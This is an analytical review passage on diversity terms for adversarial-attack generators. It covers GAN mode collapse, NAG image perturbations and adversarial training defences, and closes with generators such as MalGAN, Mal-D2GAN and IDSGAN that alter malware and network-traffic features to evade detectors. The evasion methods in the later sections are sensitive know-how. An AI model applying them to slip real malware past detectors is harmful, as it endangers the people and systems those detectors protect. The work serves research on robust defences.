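Variety and realism improve together up to a point, because a collapsed generator matches varied data poorly. Between 8 and 20, variety rose slightly while the distance from the real images more than tripled.

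Kaneko and Harada (2019), in *Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, applied the diversity-sensitive term to a generator that, like an attack generator, outputs a pattern to be added to an image. They wanted to learn clean images from noisy ones, so they trained one generator for images and another for noise. The noise generator learned faster and collapsed early in training. Adding the term with $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.02 improved FID for all the models they tested on four kinds of noise. On clean training images, where the noise generator should produce no noise and variety was therefore unwanted, these weights worsened FID only slightly, by less than 1.0.

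### Recovering the latent vector from the output

If many latent vectors lead to the same output, the one that produced it can't be identified from the output. Several regularisers therefore train a second network to predict the latent vector from the output, and use its error as a loss.

Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, start from real data. An encoder $E$ turns a real image $x$ into a latent vector, and the generator tries to rebuild the image from it. Written as a quantity to minimise, their two additional terms are

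$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p_r}\big[\lambda_1\,d(x,\,G(E(x)))-\lambda_2\log D(G(E(x)))\big]$$

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second rewards copies that the discriminator accepts as real. If the generator never produces images from some rare mode, random latent vectors give it no gradient towards that mode. The training set still contains real images from the mode, so the terms push $G(E(x))$ towards it at every pass. Che and colleagues compared a standard convolutional GAN with a regularised one in four settings, on the test with 1,000 combinations of three digits. Regularisation reduced the number of missing combinations from 205 to 32, 204 to 72, 103 to 43 and 89 to 32. The terms cannot help an attack generator find unknown attacks, because they work only with examples of every mode.

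VEEGAN (Srivastava et al.) adds a penalty in latent space. A reconstructor network $F$ estimates $z$ from $G(z)$, and the loss includes the error $\|z-F(G(z))\|^2$. If two equally likely latent vectors give the same output, the best estimate is the point halfway between them, which is wrong for both. After complete collapse, the best $F$ can do is output the average latent vector, and for a standard normal $z$ with $k$ dimensions the expected error is $k$. The full method also trains $F$ on real data, but this error can be computed from the generator's outputs alone, so an attacker can use it against a frozen target.

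Networks that run the generator backwards, called encoders, need extra memory and training time and can be harder to train. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the FID of BicycleGAN, which uses an encoder, rose from 63 with eight latent numbers to 111 with 256. With the ratio term, which needs no encoder, the FID rose from 57 to 61 over the same range.

### Pairing each output with its latent vector

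*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, published in April 2026, replaces the estimate of $z$ with a multiple-choice test. The generator turns $B$ latent vectors into $B$ outputs. A pairing network maps latent vectors and outputs into a common space and gives every combination a similarity score $\ell_{ij}$, for output $i$ and latent vector $j$. The loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pair}}=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[-\log\frac{e^{\ell_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{\ell_{ij}}}\right]$$

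The fraction is the probability that the pairing network assigns to the correct latent vector. The program updates the generator and the pairing network together to lower this loss, while the discriminator trains as usual.

With a batch of 64, the pairing network cannot tell the 64 candidates apart if the generator has completely collapsed, so the average loss is at least $\ln 64\approx4.16$. If the generator has eight distinct outputs, each shared by eight latent vectors, the minimum is $\ln 8\approx2.08$. If every output is recognisable, the loss can approach zero but cannot go below it, so the reward for variety is bounded without a separate ceiling. The loss also ranks the two generators in the ratio example correctly, since the one with only two outputs cannot score below about $\ln 32\approx3.47$.

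The paper tests the regulariser with and without R1, a penalty on the discriminator's slope at real data points. It uses two target distributions, a mixture of several Gaussian clusters and a ring with points spread evenly around it.

| Training | Mixture: recall | Mixture: coverage | Ring: recall | Ring: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 0.184 | 0.083 | 0.754 | 0.336 |
| R1 | 0.267 | 0.283 | 0.948 | 0.372 |
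| Pairing | 0.494 | 0.483 | 0.962 | 0.851 |
| Pairing and R1 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.944 | 0.841 |

On the mixture, R1 led the generator to every cluster, but its points bunched tightly inside each one. Pairing spread the points out within the clusters it reached but missed the bottom cluster. Combining the two covered every cluster and spread the points within each. On the ring, which has no separate clusters, pairing alone worked as well as pairing with R1. The results support treating mode dropping and many-to-one collapse as separate faults, each with its own remedy.

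The paper also replaced the ordinary GAN loss with R3GAN's paired loss. In its plots, R3GAN still collapsed many-to-one on both toy targets. The digit test cannot detect many-to-one collapse, so R3GAN's perfect score there is consistent with this result.

On small photographs, pairing helped most when training was otherwise weak. Without data augmentation, which shows the discriminator altered copies of the images, coverage rose from 0.637 to 0.731, while precision and recall barely changed. With augmentation, coverage rose only from 0.780 to 0.784. Raising the weight $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased coverage from 0.681 to 0.731 without lowering precision. Doubling it to 0.1 added only 0.005 to coverage and lowered precision from 0.677 to 0.650.

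### Rewarding entropy

Dong and colleagues add the weighted entropy of the perturbation distribution, $\lambda\mathcal H(p(\delta))$, to the quantity the attacker maximises. They compute the entropy in one of two ways, depending on the form of the distribution.

The simpler form has an explicit formula. Each component of the perturbation is $\delta=\epsilon\tanh(\mu+\sigma r)$, where $r$ is random noise from a bell curve, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are adjustable, and the function $\tanh$ keeps $\delta$ within the size limit $\epsilon$. The entropy is the average over $r$ of

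$$\frac{r^2}{2}+\frac{\log 2\pi}{2}+\log\sigma+\log\big(1-\tanh^2(\mu+\sigma r)\big)+\log\epsilon$$

The $\log\sigma$ term has slope $1/\sigma$, so the push towards a wider spread grows as the distribution narrows, which prevents the distribution from shrinking to a point. The next term pushes the perturbation away from the edges of the allowed range. But this form gives variety around one centre, so it cannot describe two unrelated attacks on the same image.

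A generator that computes $\delta=g(z;x)$ can describe such a distribution, but its entropy has no usable formula. Dong and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead. For a given image $x$, two ways of writing the information that $z$ and $\delta$ share lead to

$$\mathcal H(\delta)=\mathcal H(z)-\mathcal H(z\mid\delta)+\mathcal H(\delta\mid z)$$

The first term on the right is constant, because the distribution of $z$ never changes. The last is constant if one treats each output as a very narrow bell curve of fixed width. Raising the entropy of the perturbations therefore means lowering $\mathcal H(z\mid\delta)$, the uncertainty about $z$ that remains for someone who has seen $\delta$. The exact distribution of $z$ given $\delta$ is unknown, so a network supplies an approximation $q(z\mid\delta)$. For any $q$,

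$$-\mathcal H(z\mid\delta)=\mathbb E\big[\log q(z\mid\delta)\big]+\mathbb E\big[KL\big(p(z\mid\delta)\,\|\,q(z\mid\delta)\big)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\log q(z\mid\delta)\big]$$

because a KL divergence is never negative. The generator and $q$ train together to raise the right-hand side, and the bound is exact when $q$ matches the true distribution.

Dong and colleagues use a Gaussian for $q$, and the network computes its mean $m(\delta)$ and its spread. If the spread were fixed, $\log q$ would be a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance $\|z-m(\delta)\|^2$, which is the reconstruction error in VEEGAN. Rewarding entropy is therefore closely related to recovering the latent vector.

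The bound rewards being able to recover $z$ from the output, which is a stricter demand than variety. Suppose $z$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and one generator returns $z$ while another returns $2|z|-1$. Both produce every value between −1 and 1 equally often, so their outputs are equally varied. But each output of the second generator could have come from either of two opposite values of $z$. A Gaussian $q$ has only one peak and fits this badly, so the bound scores the second generator lower.

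Dong and colleagues trained with $\lambda=0.01$ in most experiments. They tested weights from 0 to 1 using the explicit formula and a generator that computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the image. Larger weights generally gave higher entropy and a more robust classifier, but robustness fell when the weight was too large. Training with a separate distribution adjusted for every image took nearly five times as long as standard adversarial training, because it averaged five samples at each step. Training with a generator was nearly twice as fast as standard adversarial training.

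### Variety that does not matter, and outputs that do not work

A diversity regulariser increases whatever its formula measures, and training tends to make the easiest changes that achieve this. Yang and colleagues trained a generator to fill in the missing centre of face photographs. When the regulariser measured distance between pixels, the faces for different latent vectors differed mainly in overall skin colour, whereas they differed in expression and identity when it measured distance between features inside the discriminator. Realism was almost identical (FIDs of 13.95 and 13.94), but diversity, measured by LPIPS, was 0.01 with pixels and 0.05 with features.

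An attack generator can vary its output superficially even more easily than an image generator, because its perturbations do not have to look like anything. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' perturbations have similar effects on the classifier but are nearly perpendicular, so a pull-away term on raw pixels would already be close to its minimum. Mopuri and colleagues instead compare the target's internal responses to perturbed images, so differences between perturbations count only if they change those responses.

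Methods that recover $z$ can reward superficial differences between outputs. They only require that a network can tell the outputs apart, so a generator could repeat one attack and add a different faint mark in one corner of the picture for each latent vector. The pairing loss would fall to nearly zero, but a defence against the underlying attack would still stop every output.

Size limits can also make a diversity regulariser measure differences that the final perturbations don't have. Suppose a generator proposes changes of $3\epsilon$ and $5\epsilon$ to the same pixel, and both are then clipped to the allowed $\epsilon$. The final perturbations are identical at that pixel, but a distance computed before clipping treats them as different. Computing the distance after clipping fixes this, but the gradient is then zero wherever the limit applies, so the regulariser can no longer change those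 pixels.

Other terms achieve real variety by spreading outputs into places where they do not belong. In a grid of 25 Gaussian clusters, *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* compared Mao and colleagues' ratio term with other methods:

| Training | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 0.728 | 0.947 | 0.218 |
| R1 | 0.634 | 0.911 | 0.314 |
| Ratio term and R1 | 0.354 | 0.940 | 0.255 |
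| Pairing and R1 | 0.759 | 0.940 | 0.432 |

With the ratio term, only about a third of the points lay near real data, and coverage was lower than with R1 alone. On small photographs without augmentation, the same term cut coverage from 0.637 to 0.460 and raised FID from 9.2 to 16.5. Mao and colleagues had found better FIDs with their term. The results probably differ because Pix2Pix ignored $z$ almost completely, so nearly any response to it was an improvement, whereas the photograph generator in the later comparison already produced varied images. That comparison also comes from the designers of a competing method, and a smaller weight might have done less damage, as it did for Kaneko and Harada.

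In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator keeps such excesses in check. Mao and colleagues describe a "virtuous circle" in which the regulariser pushes outputs into unexplored regions and the discriminator, by training on those outputs, becomes better at guiding the generator there. A frozen target does not learn from the outputs, so its guidance cannot improve in this way, and the distance terms reward failed attacks for being different just as much as successful ones. The diversity weight alone must therefore limit the excesses.

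Mubashar and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Epistemic Generative Adversarial Networks*, still list lack of diversity as a major problem for GANs, and note that existing remedies often add computation or do worse where outputs should be similar. Yang and colleagues suggest learning $\lambda$ and $\tau$ during training until the generator's variety matches that of the data. An attacker has no data to match, so they have to choose the weight by training with several values and measuring variety and success at each.

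## What did diversity terms do in the image experiments?

The main controlled experiments on images date from 2017 to 2021. Limiting the size of the perturbation keeps an image's correct label the same, so a program can check automatically whether an attack worked. Newer designs have since replaced most of the classifiers involved, so the absolute fooling rates are out of date, but the comparisons within each experiment are still informative. For example, Mopuri and colleagues trained their generator, NAG, at three diversity weights and measured fooling rate and variety at each.

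### Two perturbations on one photograph

To NAG's fooling loss, $-\log(1-q'_c)$, Mopuri and colleagues add this diversity loss:

$$L_d=-\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f^i(x_n+\delta_n),\,f^i(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big)$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $x_n$ is a photograph, $\delta_n$ is its perturbation, $\delta_{n'}$ is another perturbation from the same batch, $f^i$ is the output of the classifier's layer $i$, and $d$ is a distance.

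In each training step, the program draws $B$ latent vectors and $B$ photographs and adds one perturbation to each photograph. It then shuffles the perturbations and adds them to the unaltered photographs, so that each photograph gets a different perturbation from before. The classifier processes both altered batches, as well as the unaltered photographs to get the original labels for the fooling loss. The two altered copies of each photograph show the same picture, so any difference between the classifier's outputs for them comes from the perturbations.

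In the main experiments, $f^i$ is the classifier's output of 1,000 class probabilities and $d$ is the cosine distance. Probabilities are never negative, so the distance lies between 0 and 1 and needs no imposed upper limit. Two perturbations that look different but lead to the same label receive almost no diversity reward.

The distance treats the original label like any other, however. If one perturbation turns a viper into a "dome" and the other leaves it a "viper", they score as well as two perturbations that cause different errors. Suppose the generator can push a photograph to either of two wrong labels with full confidence, or can fail and leave the classifier 99% sure of the original label. A failure costs $-\log 0.01\approx4.6$ in fooling loss. If a share $r$ of outputs fail and the rest split evenly between the wrong labels, two outputs give different labels with probability $1-r^2-(1-r)^2/2$.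 When both losses are averages over the batch, the total is lowest at

$$r=\frac13\Big(1-\frac{4.6}{\lambda}\Big)$$

A large weight $\lambda$ on the diversity term can make it optimal for some attacks to fail. The optimal share of failures is zero for any $\lambda$ below 4.6 and about 18% at $\lambda=10$.

Mopuri and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ in their main experiments. The generator turned ten random numbers into a perturbation that changed no pixel value by more than 10. They trained it on 10,000 photographs, ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others. With 50 or 100 random numbers, the fooling rates were very close to those with ten, but the perturbations looked less varied.

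### Fooling rates against the earlier method

Mopuri and colleagues compared NAG with the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. These are the fooling rates on the network that each attack trained against:

| Target | NAG | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.4% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 77.6% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.2% | 84.0% |

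Each NAG figure averages 100 perturbations, with a standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points, so nearly all of the generator's outputs worked about equally well. NAG's perturbations also transferred better to networks that were not used to train the generator. Across the 36 pairings of target and attacked network with figures for both methods, NAG averages 66.9% and the earlier method 57.7%.

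The diversity term may have had little to do with this. NAG also introduced a new fooling loss and used a trained generator instead of searching for each perturbation separately. Training against several classifiers raised transfer too. A generator trained against four networks fooled three others 76.4% of the time on average, compared with 71.3% for the best generator trained against only one of the four.

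On VGG-F, 257 labels account for 95% of predictions with NAG, compared with 173 for the earlier method. Mopuri and colleagues credit the diversity loss with the difference. NAG's figure comes from the average label distribution of ten perturbations, which can include many labels even if each perturbation favours only a few. Mopuri and colleagues do not state how many perturbations produced the 173. If it was one, averaging alone would give NAG an advantage.

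### What variety cost on ResNet-50

The weighting test comes closer to isolating the diversity term, because only $\lambda$ changes. The first three columns below are from Mopuri and colleagues, and the last two are derived from those three.

| $\lambda$ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions | Images not fooled | Fewest labels these images can occupy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 | 10.96% | 60 |
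| 1 | 86.64% | 315 | 13.36% | 84 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 | 23.74% | 187 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added 62 labels and lowered the fooling rate by 2.4 points. Raising it from 1 to 10 added only 33 more labels and lowered the fooling rate by another 10.4 points. The standard deviation across ten runs on VGG-F was about 0.1 points, so even the 2.4-point drop is probably not due to chance.

The label count is only a proxy for variety, since images that resist the attack add to it. At $\lambda=10$, 23.74% of the images resisted. At most 5% of all predictions can fall outside the 348 counted labels, so resisting images with counted labels make up at least 18.74% of all images. The test set has 50 images per class, or 0.1% of the total. If the classifier's original predictions are spread about as evenly, these images cover at least 187 labels. The same calculation gives 84 labels at $\lambda=1$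 and 60 at $\lambda=0.1$.

When the weight rises from 1 to 10, the highest weight, this minimum rises by 103 and the measured count by 33, so failed attacks could account for the whole apparent gain in variety. When the weight rises from 0.1 to 1, the minimum rises by 24 and the count by 62, so more of that gain is likely to be real.

The three runs show that changing the weight trades fooling rate against label count. Because there was no run at $\lambda=0$, they don't show whether the generator would have collapsed without the diversity term. A generator trained only to fool the classifier might have reached 250 labels, in which case the weight of 0.1 did almost nothing, or it might have reached 50.

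The choice of layer for the comparison rests on weaker evidence. On VGG-F, Mopuri and colleagues tried two of the classifier's internal layers and its final probabilities, which gave fooling rates of 93.9%, 94.8% and 93.6% respectively. They chose the final probabilities because the resulting perturbations looked more varied. They also generated perturbations at ten points between two latent vectors. The patterns changed smoothly and the fooling rates stayed high, so the generator responds to its latent vector. But the patterns could all exploit the same weakness, and they did not train a classifier on some of the perturbations to see whether the others still fooled it.

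### Do varied attacks train better defences?

Baluja and Fischer suggested in 2017 that a classifier might become more robust if it were trained against a changing set of varied attacks from generators. Mopuri and colleagues made a similar argument for NAG. Neither group tested the idea.

One reason to doubt that variety helps is that no mixture of perturbations has a higher average loss than the single worst one. Variety can therefore help only if the usual search misses dangerous perturbations. That search is typically projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small fast-gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the allowed size after each one. Dong and colleagues started PGD from several random points for each of 100 test images, and the results were 1.56 apart on average. Samples from their learned distributions were 1.95 apart and fooled classifiers about equally well.

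Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier against a recursive generator in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*. The generator takes random numbers as input and refines its perturbation over ten steps. They report better robustness to several white-box and black-box attacks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

Jang and colleagues used very different diversity weights for different datasets. The settings in their code repository, *l2l da*, are 0.02 for digits, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They note that they stopped training early based on test set performance. This tends to inflate a robustness score, because the same data are used to select the classifier and to measure it.

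Dong and colleagues tested three versions of their training method, which uses entropy-regularised distributions. One adjusts a separate distribution for every image, another uses a generator to compute each distribution's centre and spread, and the most flexible uses a generator with a latent vector. The table gives accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then accuracy under attack on three data sets. An image counts as correct under attack only if the classifier classifies it correctly under all six attacks.

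| Training method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked | House numbers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with PGD | 86.91% | 48.26% | 24.49% | 73.38% |
| Distribution per image | 86.89% | 50.56% | 27.13% | 75.55% |
| Generator of centre and spread | 87.82% | 50.04% | 26.87% | 75.00% |
| Generator with latent vector | 88.00% | 49.81% | 26.80% | 74.13% |

All three versions beat standard adversarial training, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Only the generator with a latent vector can represent several unrelated attacks on one image, but it gained the least on every data set.

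The advantage also shrank against a stronger baseline. Dong and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a larger network and a recent training recipe that included early stopping. Standard adversarial training then reached 54.20% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, up from 49.40%. Their own versions reached between 54.43% and 55.01%, so their lead fell from about two points to less than one. Early stopping limits overfitting to the training attacks, and varied perturbations may partly do the same.

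### Separating the generator from the variety

A defence trained against a varied generator may improve because the generator is varied or just because it is learned. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) trained a classifier against a learned attack generator with no stated diversity term, and reported that this significantly outperformed existing adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If that is right, a learned generator helps even without added variety.

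Dong and colleagues could not reproduce those results when they retrained the method with their own settings, using the same classifier and generator designs as for their own method. Under the 100-step PGD attack, the retrained method reached 47.14% accuracy, 2.3 points below standard adversarial training (49.40%). Their own generator, with a latent vector and an entropy term, reached 51.23%, so learning distributions added 4.1 points. Against the single-step fast gradient sign method, the version without distributions did slightly better (65.50% compared with 64.89%), which suggests that it had overfitted to weak attacks.

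The designers of the winning method ran this comparison, and it combines two changes, random outputs and the entropy reward. Their test of entropy weights from 0 to 1 separates the effects of these changes better, and moderate weights gave the most robust classifiers.

Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) ran a more direct ablation in *FaceGuard*, removing one component at a time. They were defending face recognition against attackers who alter a photograph so that the system no longer matches it to the right person. Their generator receives a face and a latent vector and trains against a frozen face matcher. The diversity loss is Mao and colleagues' ratio term, with a weight of 1. A detector trains at the same time to tell altered faces from real ones, and another network tries to remove the perturbations.

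The test set contained 9,164 real photographs and the same number of altered ones for each of six attacks. A detector trained on those six attacks, with no generator, averaged 97.12% accuracy. One trained against the generator without the diversity loss averaged 98.23%, although it had not trained on the six attacks. Adding the diversity loss raised the average to 99.81%, which cut the mean error from 1.77% to 0.19%.

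| Measure | No learned generator | Generator without the variety term | Generator with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy under 100-step PGD | 49.40% | 47.14% | 51.23% |
| Face detector, mean over six attacks | 97.12% | 98.23% | 99.81% |
| Face detector, on AdvFaces | 91.72% | 95.42% | 99.84% |

AdvFaces, in the last row, uses a trained generator and was the most effective of the six attacks against face recognition. Variety helped in both studies, but their results differ on whether a learned generator helps without it. They also measure different things, since a detector only has to notice an attack, while a robust classifier has to classify the input correctly despite it. Each figure appears to come from a single training run.

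Another of Deb and colleagues' tests limits how much of the detector's accuracy one can credit to the diversity loss. When they trained a detector on the outputs of an already finished generator, its accuracy on AdvFaces was 52.01%, barely better than guessing. The detector reached 99.84% when it trained alongside the generator, which exposed it to attacks from every stage of the generator's development. Drawing new latent vectors for one finished generator gave far too little variety.

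### Stronger attacks and later work

Robustness figures depend heavily on which attacks the researchers try. In Dong and colleagues' results, a defence called feature scattering withstood a 100-step PGD attack on 68.81% of images but all six attacks on only 37.40%. Their own method held up much better across the six attacks. It also kept its lead, at 55.7% to 56.3% compared with 54.4%, against an attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs, so it probably does not work just by hiding useful gradients. They did not test it against AutoAttack, a combination of attacks from the same year that became a standard check on robustness claims.

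FaceGuard's tests were easier in one important respect, because the six attacks aimed to fool ArcFace, a face matcher, and took no account of the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could also train against it, and the 99.81% figure does not measure resistance to that.

Deb and colleagues also applied Jang and colleagues' defence to ArcFace. At a threshold that wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs of different people, ArcFace matched 34.27% of attacked photographs to the right person without the defence and 16.76% with it. Three other methods that aim to make the matcher robust, including ordinary adversarial training, did about as badly, at 11.23% to 17.97%. The defence therefore probably failed because adversarial training is hard to move from classification to face matching, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of variety.

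Later defences make more modest claims or seek other kinds of variety. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) adds a regulariser that pushes its generator towards diverse perturbations, arguing that PGD's attacks vary too little during training. It reports robustness comparable to that of other methods on CIFAR and house numbers. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2021) trains a noise generator to lower a classifier's error on several types of perturbation at once, and reports large gains over earlier defences with little extra computation. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* varies the kind of change its generator makes to an image, because defences trained on one kind often fail against others. A diversity term that only spreads perturbations within a single size limit does not address that failure.

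## How are such generators used against malware and intrusion detectors, and do they collapse?

Limiting the size of a change to an image keeps its correct label the same, but a size limit doesn't ensure that altered software still works. Changing one byte can stop a program from running, while adding a large block of code may not affect its behaviour. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, point out that a change to malware must preserve both the file's function and its ability to run.

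Most attack generators avoid this difficulty by altering feature vectors instead of files. A feature vector is a fixed-length list of numbers that a malware or intrusion detector usually computes from a program or network connection.

### How constraints shrink the set of valid outputs

Many features are discrete. A feature may be 1 if a program calls a particular operating system function and 0 if it does not, so it can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Other features depend on one another. In NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network records, one feature counts recent connections to the same machine and another gives the share of them that used the same service. If the count is 4, the share must be a multiple of ¼, so a generator that fills in the two numbers separately will often produce an impossible pair. Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Practical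 Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, write that such rules "vastly shrink" the space of legal perturbations.

Dependencies between functions can greatly reduce the number of versions available to a generator. Suppose a program lacks 100 of the functions a detector looks for, and an attacker may add any of them. That allows $2^{100}$ versions, about $10^{30}$. If the functions only work in groups of five, there are 20 groups and $2^{20}$ versions, about a million, and only some of those fool the detector. A generator with few distinct outputs may have collapsed, or it may have found most of the versions that work. Nobody knows how many valid versions would fool a real detector, so the two cases are hard to tell apart.

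Discrete features also hide the effect of the latent vector. A neural network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the program rounds it. If changing the latent vector moves the output from 0.6 to 0.9, the rounded value is still 1. A diversity regulariser applied before rounding would count these outputs as different, as happens with images when the regulariser is applied before clipping.

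### MalGAN

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, built their generator, MalGAN, on 160 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a program calls a certain system function. The generator receives a malware vector $m$ and a latent vector $z$ of ten random numbers, and returns 160 numbers $o$, which the program rounds to $o'$. The adversarial version is

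$$m'=m \lor o'$$

where $\lor$ means that a feature is 1 if it is 1 in either vector. The generator can thus add features but never remove one, since removing a function such as the one that writes files might break the malware.

Hu and Tan assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses and can see its verdicts, but nothing else. They train a substitute detector $D$ on those verdicts for benign programs and for the generator's own outputs. The generator then lowers the malware probability that the substitute assigns:

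$$L_G=\mathbb E_{m,z}\,\log D(\max(m,o))$$

The unrounded $o$ appears here because rounding would block the gradient.

Hu and Tan used 180,000 programs from a sharing website, about 30% of them malware. The six detectors they attacked caught between 92% and 96% of the unaltered test malware, but none caught more than 0.19% after MalGAN changed it. When the detector and MalGAN trained on separate programs, the highest detection rate was 2.11%.

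A completely collapsed generator could achieve the same rates. Logistic regression, one of the six detectors, computes a weighted sum of the features. Adding a feature with a negative weight lowers the sum, whatever else the program contains. $L_G$ does not penalise the number of additions, so the generator minimises its loss against such a detector by adding every feature with a negative weight, for every program and every latent vector. The final vectors would still differ between programs, because each keeps its original features.

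According to Hu and Tan, the latent vector $z$ lets the generator produce diverse versions of a single malware vector, but they never measured this. A simple check would be to hold one program fixed, draw many values of $z$, and count the distinct results.

Concentrated output may even help the attack. Hu and Tan compared MalGAN with an older method that uses the gradients of a substitute detector to alter each program separately. A random forest, a detector that combines many decision trees, still caught 90.96% of the test programs altered by the older method. Retraining the substitute on the altered programs lowered detection to 46.18% on the training programs but only to 90.12% on new ones. Hu and Tan attribute MalGAN's advantage to the greater capacity of a neural generator. Another possible reason is that a substitute only has to match the real detector where the generator's outputs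 lie, which is easier if they lie close together.

### Ten rounds of retraining

Hu and Tan's main argument is that an attacker can adapt quickly to a retrained detector. After they retrained the random forest on MalGAN's outputs, it detected 100% of them. They then retrained MalGAN against the new detector, and detection fell to 0% within one pass through the data. They repeated this ten times with the same result. They conclude that an attacker can keep changing the distribution of adversarial malware, so that a detector never finds stable patterns to learn.

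The first half of each round resembles the split test for collapse, in which a defender trains on some of a generator's attacks and tests on the rest. The retrained forest caught every adversarial version of both the training and the test malware. If it had trained only on the versions of the training malware, it also caught every attack it had not seen, as one would expect after collapse. But Hu and Tan give no false-alarm rate for the retrained forest, and a detector that labelled every program malware would also catch every attack.

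The second half suggests that each generator used only part of the forest's weaknesses. If one generator had covered most of them, a detector trained on its outputs would have left few for the next generator to exploit. Instead, a single pass was enough every time. Hu and Tan do not state whether the forest kept the samples from earlier rounds. If it did not, the generator could have alternated between two patterns for all ten rounds, much as the GAN in Metz and colleagues' experiment moved from cluster to cluster.

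So the experiment supports the claim that retraining a generator is quick, but it shows variety only between successive generators, not within any one of them. Hu and Tan add that defenders need a long time to collect enough samples. That time depends on the variety within one generator, so it is much shorter if the generator has collapsed. If a generator has $N$ equally common patterns and the defender has caught $n$ samples, the expected share of its future output with a pattern the defender has not seen is $(1-1/N)^n$. With 20 samples, that is about 1% for a generator with five patterns and 98% for one with a thousand.

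### Least-squares losses and a second detector

Later variants of MalGAN replace the logarithm in its loss with a square, partly to counter mode collapse. *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* introduced this squared loss mainly to prevent vanishing gradients.

With the least-squares loss, the generator minimises $\frac12 D^2$, where $D$ is again the substitute's malware probability. This is still an average over single outputs, so it does not penalise repetition. The gradients do change. If $D$ comes from a raw score through a sigmoid, the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the slopes with respect to that score are

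$$\text{MalGAN: } 1-D \qquad\qquad \text{least squares: } D^2(1-D)$$

For a sample that the substitute confidently detects, with $D=0.99$, both slopes are about 0.01, so the least-squares loss doesn't reduce vanishing gradients here. For a sample that already passes, with $D=0.1$, MalGAN's slope is 0.9 and the least-squares slope is 0.009. MalGAN's loss therefore keeps pushing successful outputs towards whatever scores lowest, while the least-squares loss barely changes them. Outputs that succeed in different ways might therefore stay different under the least-squares loss, but this is an untested guess.

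*Mal-D2GAN* (Hoang, Pham and Bui, 2025) combines this loss, including the sigmoid, with a second detector. The first detector is a substitute for the real one, as in MalGAN. The second trains on true labels to distinguish benign programs from the generator's outputs, so it learns to flag an output that the generator repeats, even if the real detector accepts it. This could discourage collapse, or it could set off the cycling seen in ordinary GANs.

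Hoang and colleagues compared their generator with MalGAN and with Mal-LSGAN, an earlier least-squares variant, against eight detectors. Their data set has 20,000 programs, 70% of them malware. They used a fifth of it for testing, including about 2,800 pieces of malware. They then retrained five of the detectors until each caught all of the adversarial samples, and then retrained the generators. The table gives the share of adversarial malware that those five detectors caught.

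| Detector | Mal-D2GAN, first attack | Mal-LSGAN, first attack | MalGAN, first attack | Mal-D2GAN, after retraining | Mal-LSGAN, after retraining | MalGAN, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.38% | 20.59% | 31.80% | 0.29% | 100% | 16.96% |
| Decision tree | 0.10% | 1.20% | 6.33% | 0.88% | 20.07% | 36.90% |
| AdaBoost | 0.00% | 13.99% | 15.93% | 0.00% | 14.37% | 20.72% |
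| Gradient boosting | 0.18% | 14.07% | 51.33% | 0.00% | 100% | 43.61% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.16% | 0.95% | 61.31% | 14.66% | 11.14% | 87.29% |

MalGAN does far worse in Hoang and colleagues' experiments than in Hu and Tan's, where the random forest caught 0.19% of its samples. This baseline was probably undertrained, because Hoang and colleagues trained it for 20 passes through a much smaller data set, while Hu and Tan's detection rate did not approach zero until near the 40th pass.

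Mal-LSGAN failed completely against the retrained random forest and gradient boosting detectors. Its generator could have collapsed and had no gradient leading to a new weakness, or it could have needed more than the five passes allowed for retraining. Mal-D2GAN recovered against all five detectors, though nearest neighbours still caught 14.66% of its samples. Hoang and colleagues credit the second detector, but their generator also has three hidden layers to MalGAN's one, and they report no run with only the second detector removed.

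The retrained detectors also caught every sample from all three generators. If those samples were new to the detectors, neither the square nor the second detector had created enough variety for any attack to evade detection. Hoang and colleagues do not say whether the samples were new, and they report no measure of variety.

### Generators of network records

*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) adapted the approach to intrusion detectors, using the NSL-KDD dataset, in which each record has 41 features. For each category of attack, it kept the "functional" features, which define the attack, and let the generator overwrite the others. For denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a machine with traffic, the functional features describe the connection itself and the traffic of the previous two seconds. The generator also receives nine random numbers.

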